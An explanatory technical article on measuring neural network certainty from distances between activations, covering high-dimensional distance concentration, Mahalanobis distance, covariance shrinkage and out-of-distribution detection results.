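# Measuring certainty from distances between neural network activations

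## Activations, distance and three meanings of certainty

A neural network is a mathematical function that uses a series of layers to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a prediction. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and, in most designs, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums before passing the result to the next layer. The list that a layer computes for one input is called an activation. A list of *d* numbers defines a point in *d*-dimensional space, so we can measure the distance between two activations of the same length.

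Some methods use distances between activations to judge how certain a network is, or how certain it ought to be. They collect activations for a reference set of inputs, compute the activation for a new input, and measure how far it is from the reference activations or from their mean. They treat a large distance as a reason for doubt. This procedure doesn't specify which distance to measure or what "certain" means, and a method can do well under one meaning but fail under another.

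### Reading activations

Anyone who can run a model on their own machine can record its activations. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025), a system for visualising trained networks, does this with forward hooks, which are small functions attached to a layer. Each time an input passes through the layer, the hook copies the layer's output without altering the network. A thousand inputs give a thousand vectors, which form a cloud of points. People who can reach a model only through a company's interface cannot record its activations. For this reason, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) tests methods that read internal states on the open-weight Llama-3-8B but not on GPT-4o-mini.

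In an image classifier, researchers usually read the activations of the penultimate layer, the one just before the output. The output layer computes one weighted sum per class from this vector of activations and turns the sums into probabilities, so the vector already contains all the information about the image that determines the final label. Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, built an early confidence score from these activations. For a new image, they find the *k* nearest training images in that layer and calculate the share with the label the network predicted, giving nearer neighbours more weight.

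Language models are mostly transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for that token. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all earlier layers' outputs. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones; Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096. One prompt yields a vector for every token at every layer, so researchers have to choose which to use. Many use the last token, the only position that can draw on the whole prompt.

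Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. If we rotated the space and adjusted the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. A single coordinate therefore need not mean anything, and a sensible distance should not depend on the choice of axes.

### Euclidean and cosine distance

Two measures pass that test and are the most widely used. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended to *m* coordinates. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the vectors, not their lengths, and cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity.

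$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i-y_i)^2}\qquad\qquad \cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}x_i y_i}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

Here $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of *x*, its Euclidean distance from the origin. Cosine similarity runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

Both measures behave oddly when *m* is large. The coordinates of two random points can be drawn independently from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). In 2 dimensions, the points are about 1.8 apart on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.9, so some pairs nearly touch and others are far apart. In 4,096 dimensions, they are about 90.5 apart on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. Nearly every pair is between 88 and 93 apart, so the distances differ by only a few per cent.

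The reason is averaging. The squared distance is a sum of *m* independent terms. Write $\mu$ for the mean of one term and $\sigma^2$ for its variance. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives the large-*m* behaviour:

$$\mathbb{E}[d]\approx\sqrt{m\mu},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(d)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{4\mu}$$

For standard Gaussians, $\mu=2$ and $\sigma^2=8$, so at 4,096 dimensions the distance has a mean of $\sqrt{8192}\approx 90.5$ and a variance of 1. The mean grows with the square root of the dimension while the spread stays constant, so the ratio of spread to mean shrinks towards zero. Cosine similarity between independent centred vectors also clusters, around 0, with fluctuations of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.016 at 4,096 dimensions. Lopez Fune checks these effects only on synthetic points, which isolates the geometry but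 leaves open how far real activations share it.

In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (1999), Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved the classic result on this concentration of distances, which does not require independent coordinates. If the variance of the distance, relative to its squared mean, goes to zero as the dimension rises, the farthest point in a data set ends up hardly farther away than the nearest. In their simulation with a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest point was on the order of ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions.

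Contrast between distances falls as dimensions are added, but how much remains depends on the distance formula. *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* (Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, 2001) measures relative contrast, the gap between the farthest and nearest distances divided by the nearest. It shows that relative contrast falls as $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions for the whole family of measures that includes Euclidean distance and Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences along each axis. The constant is larger for Manhattan distance, which gave higher contrast than Euclidean distance in 97.1% of trials with ten uniformly distributed points in 20 dimensions. Manhattan distance is an awkward choice for a residual stream, however, because rotating the axes changes the distance but not the model's behaviour.

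Distances with low relative contrast can still carry information, but in a long vector, raw distance reacts to slight changes spread over thousands of directions and can miss a large change confined to one. Standard Gaussian points in 4,096 dimensions lie about 64 from their centroid (the mean of the group), with a standard deviation of about 0.7. If a new source produces points with a 5% larger standard deviation in every coordinate, they lie about 67 from the centroid. That is more than four standard deviations out, so raw distance detects them easily. If the new source instead shifts every point by 5 along a single direction, five times the ordinary spread in that direction, the typical distance only rises from 64.0 to 64.2, which is well within one standard deviation.

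### Manifolds and intrinsic dimension

Concentration depends on how many independent ways the data can vary, and the length of the vector only sets an upper limit on that number. Beyer and colleagues illustrated this with a second data set, in which two random numbers determined all the coordinates of each point. However many coordinates they added, the contrast between near and far stayed about the same as in one or two dimensions. Correlation alone was not enough to preserve contrast, since a third data set, in which every coordinate correlated with every other, lost it almost as fast as the fully independent one.

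The standard example of a manifold is a sheet of paper rolled up like a scroll. A manifold is a set of points that may curve but, seen from close up, looks like flat space of a fixed, lower dimension. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within it. The scroll sits in three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is two, because a position along the sheet's length and one across its width locate any point on it. Geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path that stays on the manifold. If each turn of the scroll is 10 centimetres around and neighbouring turns lie a millimetre apart, two ink dots on facing turns can be a millimetre apart in a straight line but 10 centimetres apart along the paper.

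*Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024), a monograph on searching large collections of vectors, takes the optimistic view that data points that appear high-dimensional actually lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) offers indirect support. It reports that classifiers that label a point by its nearest neighbours stay reasonably accurate in high dimensions, whereas they would be reduced to guessing if distances concentrated fully. The paper attributes this to the low intrinsic dimension of many practical data sets. Neither argument is about the activations of any particular network.

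Concentration and intrinsic dimension are nearly the same quantity. According to *Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2010), measures of intrinsic dimension generally rise as the spread of the data shrinks relative to its overall size. One such measure divides the mean distance between points by the distances' standard deviation, squares the result and halves it. For the Gaussian points above, it gives about 1.8 in 2 dimensions and about 4,100 in 4,096 dimensions.

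A low dimension does not guarantee that distances are useful. Beyer and colleagues give the corners of a many-dimensional cube as a counterexample. As a finite set of isolated points, the corners have dimension zero by the textbook definition, yet samples from them are among the worst cases for nearest-neighbour search. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) argues that concentration of distances is the wrong test altogether. It considers a distance meaningful if it is informative about the underlying truth, and neighbours can still reflect that truth even when noise makes up most of the measured distance. This test concerns outcomes rather than geometry, so applying it requires specifying which truth the distance should be informative about.

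### Familiarity, output certainty and correctness

"The model is certain" can mean at least three things.

Familiarity is how closely an input resembles the network's training data or the data in the reference set. It is a property of the input and can be high or low before the network produces an answer.

Output certainty is how concentrated the model's predicted probabilities are. A common measure is entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of option *i*. Low entropy means high certainty. A model that assigns 95% probability to one token and 5% to another has an entropy of 0.2 (with natural logarithms), while a model that assigns equal probability to ten tokens has an entropy of 2.3.

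Correctness is whether the answer is right, or the probability that it is.

An answer can have high familiarity and high output certainty and still be wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) opens with a language model that asserts that the capital of Australia is Sydney, when it is Canberra. Questions about capitals are among the most common that a model receives, so familiarity is high. The wording is fluent and the probability may be almost entirely on "Sydney", so output certainty is high too. Any distance that tracks familiarity would not reveal the error if the activation were close to those from thousands of ordinary geography questions.

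Cho and colleagues support this illustrative example with measurements from eleven open-weight models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5-14B. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, scores based on the model's output were far worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than small classifiers applied to the activations. On standard question sets, the two methods performed about equally well. Output certainty seems to differ most from correctness on questions that many people get wrong in the same way.

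Output certainty can also be high on an unfamiliar input. A classifier that has labels for only ten kinds of animal must divide its probability among those ten even when the picture shows a lorry, and it may put nearly all of it on one. A language model asked to name any city in Australia may spread its probability over a dozen names, all of them correct. Kang and colleagues describe this last case as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data or the task and can't be removed by further training. They contrast it with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model lacks, and hold that testing a score against correctness inherently tests epistemic uncertainty. That reasonably describes what the tests reward, but a model that lacks knowledge may not show any uncertainty for a score to detect, and the Sydney answer may be an example.

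### How researchers grade a certainty score

Most papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The definition of a positive case depends on which meaning of certainty is being tested. Positive cases are right answers in one study and inputs from the training distribution in another, so two AUROCs of 0.9 may measure unrelated things.

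Mandelbaum and Weinshall kept the meanings separate and tested one distance score on both error prediction and novelty detection, the task of spotting images from classes absent from training. For error prediction on a network trained the ordinary way on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, distance reached an AUROC of 0.789, against 0.833 for plain entropy. Distance beat entropy, 0.853 to 0.837, only after they retrained the network with an extra penalty that pulled images of the same class together, so the geometry that made distance useful came partly from that penalty.

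AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a working system has to use one. The false-positive rate at 95% true positives is the share of negatives that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of positives pass. If familiar inputs are the positives, it is the share of unfamiliar inputs wrongly accepted as familiar. This rate can look much worse than the AUROC for the same scores. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 43%, and a rate of 5% requires an AUROC of 0.99.

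The prediction-rejection ratio suits a system that may decline to answer. Discard the model's answers one by one, most uncertain first, and plot the precision of those that remain. Kang and colleagues compare the area under that curve with two others, one for discarding at random and one for an oracle that discards every wrong answer first:

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{unc}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{rand}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{oracle}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{rand}}}$$

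A ratio of 0 matches random rejection, 1 matches the oracle, and a slightly negative ratio is worse than random. The ratio and AUROC can rank methods differently. In their tests of Llama-3-8B on trivia questions, a method that rephrases the question and checks whether the answers agree had a higher AUROC (0.780 versus 0.763) but a lower ratio (0.590 versus 0.635) than a method that weights each token's probability by its contribution to the answer.

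All three measures depend only on how the scores rank the answers. Calibration depends on the scores' actual values. If a score is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it rates 0.8 are right. Ranking and calibration are independent. For example, a score that gives every answer the model's overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank the answers.

### From a distance to a probability

Mapping a distance into the range from 0 to 1 does not make it a probability. Mandelbaum and Weinshall's score, for example, weights each neighbour by $e^{-d}$, where *d* is its distance, and divides the weight of the neighbours that carry the predicted label by the total weight. If one neighbour has the predicted label at distance 1 and another has a different label at distance 2, the score is 0.73. Multiplying every activation in that layer by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves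 the network's predictions, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged. But the distances become 10 and 20, and the score rises to 0.99995.

To get a probability, one has to look at outcomes. Set aside examples that played no part in training the network or in building the reference set, record the distance and the outcome for each, and fit a curve from one to the other. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with two free numbers, *a* and *b*:

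$$p(\text{correct}\mid d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-bd)}}$$

If the fit gives $a=3$ and $b=0.05$, a distance of 40 becomes a probability of 0.73 and a distance of 80 becomes 0.27. Isotonic regression, the other method that Kang and colleagues describe, doesn't assume a particular curve and requires only that the probability never rise as distance grows. They also count min-max normalisation as a form of calibration. It rescales the scores so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1, which makes them easier to compare, but it doesn't use outcomes or produce probabilities.

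The examples have to be held out because the reference points were used to compute the centroid, so they lie closer to it than new inputs of the same kind do. The network is also right more often on its own training data. A curve fitted to that data would overestimate how likely the network is to be right on new inputs.

The choice of outcome also determines which kind of certainty the probability measures. Fitting distance to whether each input came from the training source gives a probability of familiarity, while fitting it to whether each answer was right gives a probability of correctness. The probability of correctness may barely change with distance if distance and error are only weakly related. Either fit holds only for inputs like the held-out ones, which is a serious limitation because the method is often meant to catch inputs unlike any seen before.

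### Four choices of distance

Researchers have proposed four main ways to measure distance between activations. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from a centroid after scaling each direction by how much past activations vary along it, so a step counts for more in a direction where they vary little. Geodesic methods assume that activations lie on a curved manifold and measure distance along it. The pullback Fisher metric treats two nearby activations as far apart when the step between them greatly changes the model's predicted probabilities. Cho and colleagues use Euclidean distance in a subspace of two to eight dimensions, which they find using answers already labelled right or wrong.

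## Distance scaled by the spread of past activations

Euclidean distance weights all directions equally, although activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. When a few coordinates vary far more than the rest, they supply nearly all of the distance. Suppose activations have two coordinates, centred on the origin, with variances of 100 and 1. The point (10, 0) is 10 units from the centroid, which is one standard deviation along the first axis. If each coordinate follows a bell curve, about a third of past activations lie at least that far out along this axis. The point (0, 5) is only 5 units from the centroid, but fewer than one activation in a million lies that far out along the second axis. Euclidean distance therefore ranks the more typical point, (10, 0), as the more unusual one.

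Mahalanobis distance is measured in standard deviations instead. It puts (10, 0) at a distance of 1 and (0, 5) at a distance of 5, so (10, 0) is now the closer point.

### Whitening

Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation is enough only if the coordinates are uncorrelated. The general formula handles correlation too:

$$d^2=(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

Here *h* is the activation, $\mu$ is the centroid and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the variances of the coordinates, and the other entries measure how each pair of coordinates varies together.

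The formula is ordinary Euclidean distance after a change of coordinates called whitening. Any covariance matrix factors as $\Sigma=V\Lambda V^\top$. The columns of *V*, the eigenvectors, are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the variance $\lambda_i$ along each of them, its eigenvalue. To whiten an activation, subtract the centroid, rotate onto the eigenvectors and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation:

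$$z=\Lambda^{-1/2}V^\top(h-\mu)$$

The whitened data have a variance of 1 in every direction. The squared length of *z* is

$$\lVert z\rVert^2=(h-\mu)^\top V\Lambda^{-1}V^\top(h-\mu)=(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)=\sum_i\frac{\ell_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

where $\ell_i$ is how far the activation lies from the centroid along direction *i*. As Oursland (2024) points out in *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance*, whitening is not unique, because rotating whitened data leaves it white. The distance is still unique, since a rotation doesn't change lengths.

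Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 1.9 along the diagonal where the coordinates are equal and 0.1 along the diagonal where they are opposite. The point (2, 2) fits this pattern, with a Euclidean distance of 2.8 from the centroid and a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. The point (1, −1) breaks the pattern, so although its Euclidean distance is only 1.4, its Mahalanobis distance is 4.5.

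If past activations are Gaussian, Mahalanobis distance is also a direct measure of how unfamiliar an activation is. The logarithm of a Gaussian's probability density equals a constant minus $d^2/2$, so ranking activations by their Mahalanobis distance $d$ is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are.

### Invariance to linear changes of coordinates

Mahalanobis distance also stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. Replace every activation *h* with $Ah+b$, where *A* is an invertible matrix and *b* a fixed vector. The recomputed centroid is $A\mu+b$ and the recomputed covariance is $A\Sigma A^\top$, so the new squared distance is

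$$(h-\mu)^\top A^\top(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}A(h-\mu)=(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

This matters because we can often change the coordinates of a network's activations without changing its behaviour. The output layer of an image classifier multiplies the penultimate activation *h* by a weight matrix *W*. If we replace *h* with $Ah$ and *W* with $WA^{-1}$, every prediction stays the same. Euclidean distance stays the same only when *A* is a rotation, while Mahalanobis distance is the same for all of these networks.

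The drawback of whitening is that it weights every direction equally, including directions in which the activations hardly vary. If the variance along some direction is 0.0001, a deviation of 0.05 counts as five standard deviations, whether or not the network uses that direction.

### Estimating the covariance

The true $\Sigma$ is unknown, so we have to estimate it from past activations. For vectors of length 4,096, it contains about 8.4 million separate numbers. The usual estimate is the sample covariance, which averages products of deviations from the centroid. *Spectrum Estimation* (2014) notes that this estimate has no inverse when there are more dimensions than samples. For example, a thousand activations span fewer than a thousand directions around their centroid, so in 4,096 dimensions the estimated variance is zero in more than 3,000 directions, and the formula divides by zero.

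Collecting more samples than dimensions removes the zeros, but large errors remain. Ledoit and Wolf (2012), in *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices*, recall their earlier finding that the largest sample eigenvalues are systematically too high and the smallest too low. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are twice as many samples as dimensions, random matrix theory predicts estimates between about 0.09 and 2.9. Mahalanobis distance divides by these estimates, so directions that should have equal weight can have weights that differ by a factor of up to 34.

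The errors also inflate the distances overall. *A shrinkage estimation for large dimensional precision matrices using random matrix theory* (2012) describes a correction that multiplies the inverse of the sample covariance by $1-m/n$, for *m* dimensions and *n* samples. Without it, the squared distances of new activations are about twice as large as they should be when *m* is half of *n*, and about ten times as large when *m* is nine-tenths of *n*. The activations used to estimate the covariance don't show this inflation, because their mean squared distance is *m* by construction. New inputs of a familiar kind can therefore look like outliers compared with the reference set, which is another reason to set thresholds on held-out examples.

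The standard remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the sample covariance *S* with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

$$\hat\Sigma=(1-\alpha)S+\alpha\bar\lambda I$$

Here $\bar\lambda$ is the mean of the sample eigenvalues, *I* is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The eigenvectors don't change, but each eigenvalue moves towards the mean. With $\alpha=0.5$ it moves halfway, so the range narrows from 0.09–2.9 to 0.54–1.96. The result always has an inverse, even with far more dimensions than samples, as *Dependency-Aware Shrinkage Priors for High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes. *Covariance Estimation* (2012), a review, presents the mixture as a compromise, since the identity matrix has very little estimation error but can be badly biased. Ledoit and Wolf's 2004 formula chooses the mixture from the data to minimise the expected squared error in the covariance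 matrix. This choice doesn't necessarily minimise the error in the inverse or the number of unfamiliar inputs that a detector misses.

At $\alpha=1$, Mahalanobis distance becomes Euclidean distance divided by a constant. *COMBOOD* (2026), which describes a detector for images, observes that adding a large constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix has the same effect. Shrinkage therefore moves Mahalanobis distance toward Euclidean distance and removes some of its invariance. Rotation and uniform rescaling leave a shrunken distance unchanged, but a general linear change can alter it because the identity matrix makes the distance depend on the current coordinates.

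Detectors often use cruder fixes. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) adds 0.00001 to every variance. *Igeood* (2022) describes using a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions with zero estimated variance, where no past activation differed from the centroid. A large deviation in one of those directions should be the clearest sign of novelty, but with a pseudo-inverse it adds nothing to the distance.

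### Distance to the nearest class

A classifier's activations tend to form one cluster per class, so a single centroid for all of them may fall in the empty space between clusters. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses one centroid per class. Later work builds on its method, which has three steps.

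1. Average the training activations of each class *c* to get its centroid $\mu_c$.
2. Subtract from every training activation the centroid of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from all the differences together.
3. Measure the squared Mahalanobis distance from a new activation to every class centroid, and take the smallest, with a minus sign, as the confidence score:

$$M(h)=-\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

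Pooling the classes makes $\Sigma$ much easier to estimate. ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, has about 1,300 training images per class, only slightly more than the 1,024 dimensions of some networks' penultimate layers.

Lee and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for sharing one covariance. Suppose that each class is Gaussian with its own centroid and the same $\Sigma$. Up to a constant, the log density of class *c* at *h* is

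$$-\tfrac12(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)=\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c-\tfrac12h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels when we compute the probability of one class against the others. This leaves a weighted sum of the activation plus a constant, which is what the output layer of an ordinary classifier computes. Having such an output layer doesn't show that the classes are Gaussian, because activations with quite different distributions can feed the same kind of layer. Lee and colleagues claim only that their activations "might" be Gaussian. As indirect support, they found that assigning each test image to the nearest centroid was about as accurate as the network's own output.

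This distance can show that an activation is unusual when the predicted probabilities do not, because it includes the term $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, which cancels from the probabilities. This term is large for activations far from all past activations. Without it, a classifier can be very confident about an activation that is far from all of its classes, as long as the activation is much closer to one class than to the others.

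Lee and colleagues added two refinements. They changed each input pixel slightly in the direction that raised the score, which separated familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly, and they combined scores from several layers, with weights fitted on examples. They tested a ResNet (a common image network) trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. Using the network's highest class probability as the score gave a false-positive rate of 67.5% at a true-positive rate of 95%. The plain Mahalanobis score reduced this to 45.5%, and adding both refinements reduced it to 3.6%.

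Much of the gain thus came from the refinements, which Lee and colleagues had tuned on 1,000 images from each source, including the unfamiliar one. Developers seldom have samples of the unfamiliar inputs a system will receive in use. When Lee and colleagues tuned on deliberately distorted training images instead, the false-positive rate for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on the house numbers rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. That was still lower than the 79.7% obtained by using the highest class probability as the measure of certainty.

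Class labels may add little to this method. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) measures distance from a single overall centroid, without using labels, and detects unfamiliar images about as well as the class-wise score. Its explanation is that the score doesn't depend on how confidently the network classifies. If so, the score measures familiarity rather than output certainty. Dropping the labels also makes the method easier to apply to language models, whose tokens come without them.

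### Subtracting what the classes share

Whitening does not prevent distances from concentrating, so ordinary variation in thousands of other directions can still hide a large departure along a single direction.

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), Ren, Fort and colleagues found a version of this problem in a real network. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10, which has similar-looking photographs of different classes, as the unfamiliar data. They split the distance into the contribution from each eigenvector. Familiar and unfamiliar images differed clearly along the 120 eigenvectors with the largest variance. They hardly differed along the others, which still contributed much of the total distance. The distance separated the two datasets with an AUROC of only 0.750.

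Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, adds two steps to the class-wise score. First, fit one more Gaussian to all the training activations with the labels ignored, which gives an overall centroid $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. Then subtract the squared distance under this background Gaussian from the squared distance to each class, before taking the minimum:

$$\mathrm{RMD}_c(h)=(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)-(h-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0)$$

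Up to constants, the relative score compares how probable the activation is under a class with how probable it is under the data as a whole. If two equally common classes are centred at −10 and 10 along one direction, each with a variance of 1, the overall variance in that direction is 101. An activation halfway between them has a squared distance of 100 from either class and 0 from the overall centroid, so its relative score is 100. Along a direction where the two classes coincide, the class Gaussian and the overall Gaussian have the same centre and spread, so the two distances cancel. Thousands of such directions can add noise to the plain score while adding almost none to the relative score.

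On the CIFAR-100 network, the AUROC rose to 0.811. The gain was larger for BERT, an early language model, on a set of user requests sorted by intent. Before further training on the task, BERT's activations gave 0.755 with the plain distance and 0.920 with the relative one. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the labelled requests, the two distances performed about equally well (0.979 for plain, 0.976 for relative). They conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the directions that don't distinguish the classes, which leaves little for the relative distance to cancel.

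In a small network that sorts DNA sequences, the AUROC of the plain distance peaked at 0.662 early in training, then fell to 0.531, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, while accuracy on test sequences kept rising from 82.2% to 85.7%. The AUROC of the relative distance improved along with accuracy and ended at 0.690.

Because of this cancellation, the relative score can miss some unusual inputs. If an input departs from the mean by 30 standard deviations along a direction that all classes share, both terms grow by 900 and the relative score doesn't change. Ren and colleagues aimed to detect unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones, for which this weakness matters less than it would for pure noise.

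Later evidence shows that low-variance directions can carry useful signal. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, recomputed the distance for a range of vision models using only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance directions. Some models needed only a few high-variance directions, while one vision transformer detected unfamiliar images best with mainly low-variance ones. Which directions are useful seems to depend on how the network was trained, and whitening alone can't identify them.

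### Activations of unequal length

By 2025 the class-wise score was known to work very well on some large image networks and badly on others, with no obvious link to how accurately they classified. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) begins with two examples. SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, classifies 87.1% of ImageNet test images correctly. ViT-B/16, a plainer vision transformer trained with a recipe of image distortions and regularisation called augreg, classifies 84.5% correctly. Müller and Hein tested the score with both networks on NINCO, a collection of images from outside ImageNet's classes that its makers checked for stray members of those classes. The score's false-positive rate was 58.2% with the more accurate SwinV2-B and 31.3% with ViT-B/16.

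Müller and Hein attribute the difference to the lengths of the activations. High-dimensional Gaussian vectors all have nearly the same length, for the same reason that their distances concentrate. Müller and Hein prove that, for any centroid and covariance, the squared length of such a vector stays close to the sum of the covariance's eigenvalues plus the squared length of the centroid. The ViT's activations roughly fit this pattern, but SwinV2's do not. The lengths of SwinV2's activations vary widely both between and within classes, with heavy tails, meaning extreme values are far more common than under a Gaussian.

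The assumption of a shared covariance also fails. Müller and Hein measured how much the variances of individual classes differ from the pooled variance, and got 0.26 for SwinV2 compared with 0.05 for the ViT.

Because of these failures, short activations in SwinV2 get small Mahalanobis distances and long ones get large distances, whether or not the image is familiar. Müller and Hein attribute this to the large differences in average activation length between classes. Presumably a short activation is almost always close to the centroid of some class with short activations. They confirmed the link by rescaling the activations of unfamiliar images. Lengthening the activations made the images easier to detect, and shortening them made the images harder to detect. The score also often accepts plain black or single-colour images as familiar, because such images excite the network weakly and produce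 short activations.

They fix this by dividing every activation by its own length, $h/\lVert h\rVert$, which leaves only the vector's direction. They do this before computing the centroids and the covariance, and do the same to each new activation. They tested the method on 44 publicly available ImageNet models and five sets of unfamiliar images, including NINCO. The table gives false-positive rates at 95% true positives for four of the models and the average of all 44.

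| Model | ImageNet accuracy | NINCO, before → after | Mean of five sets, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 87.1% | 58.2% → 31.3% | 41.6% → 26.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 88.2% | 34.6% → 18.4% | 27.8% → 18.8% |
| ViT-B/16 (augreg) | 84.5% | 31.3% → 35.7% | 25.7% → 28.3% |
| ResNet50 | 80.9% | 69.9% → 61.0% | 49.5% → 52.0% |
| Average of 44 models | 84.4% | 53.8% → 42.9% | 42.5% → 34.9% |

Averaged over the five sets, the rate fell for 41 of the 44 models, and Mahalanobis++ was the best of the detectors compared on 30 of them. Two of the three exceptions are vision transformers trained with augreg. Their activations already had well-behaved lengths, so the explanation predicts that the fix would not help them. The relative score also improved for 39 models, but by less (from 41.8% to 38.9% on average). The fix also solved the problem with blank images. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with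 simple synthetic images and counted a test as failed if the false-positive rate reached 10%. Before the fix, SwinV2 failed 10 of them and a transformer pretrained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions, failed 14. With the fix, both models passed all 17.

Scaling also brought SwinV2's activations closer to the method's assumptions. The tails became lighter, and the mismatch between class variances fell from 0.26 to 0.12. If the shared covariance fits, the familiar images that the detector wrongly rejects should come evenly from all 1,000 classes. After scaling, they came from 728 classes, up from 634. The fit is still imperfect, and even with the improved score, the detector accepts over a third of unfamiliar images on average.

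Scaling activations to unit length removes the linear invariance that made Mahalanobis distance attractive. For example, the vector (3, 4) scales to (0.6, 0.8). If we first stretch the first axis by ten, we get (30, 4), which scales to about (0.99, 0.13). No single linear map turns all the vectors scaled without the stretch into those scaled after it. Rotating the axes or multiplying all activations by the same number still doesn't change the distance, but two networks with identical predictions can now give different scores. The scaled distance also can't detect an input whose activation is unusual only in its length.

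Janiak and colleagues make the amount of scaling adjustable by dividing the activations by $\lVert h\rVert^\beta$. Setting $\beta=0$ leaves the activations unchanged, and $\beta=1$ gives Mahalanobis++. The best value varied strongly between models and data sets. Choosing $\beta$ for each model using only familiar data usually worked better than fixing it at 0 or 1, which suggests that length carries some useful information but isn't always worth keeping.

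### Whether networks compute such distances themselves

All of these methods impose a distance on activations from outside. Alan Oursland proposes that networks compute Mahalanobis distances on their own. His starting point is algebraic. Along one eigenvector *v* with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the distance of an input *x* from a centroid is

$$\left|\frac{v^\top(x-\mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\right|=|w^\top x+b|,\qquad w=\frac{v}{\sqrt{\lambda}},\quad b=-\frac{v^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

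The right-hand side describes a neuron that takes a weighted sum, adds a constant and applies the absolute value. Under this interpretation, a small output means that the input is close to a learned prototype, whereas researchers usually take a large output to mean that a feature is present. The identity is correct and shows that a neuron could compute such a distance, but it doesn't show that training leads neurons to do so.

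Oursland (2024), in *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, tested small networks with one hidden layer, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Some used the absolute value as their activation function, and others used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying the hidden units' inputs by anything from 0.1 to 2 barely affected accuracy. Shifting those inputs by more than about 3% of their range in the ReLU networks, or 1% in the absolute-value networks, lowered accuracy. Oursland concludes that the networks rely on distances from a boundary rather than on the size of the activations.

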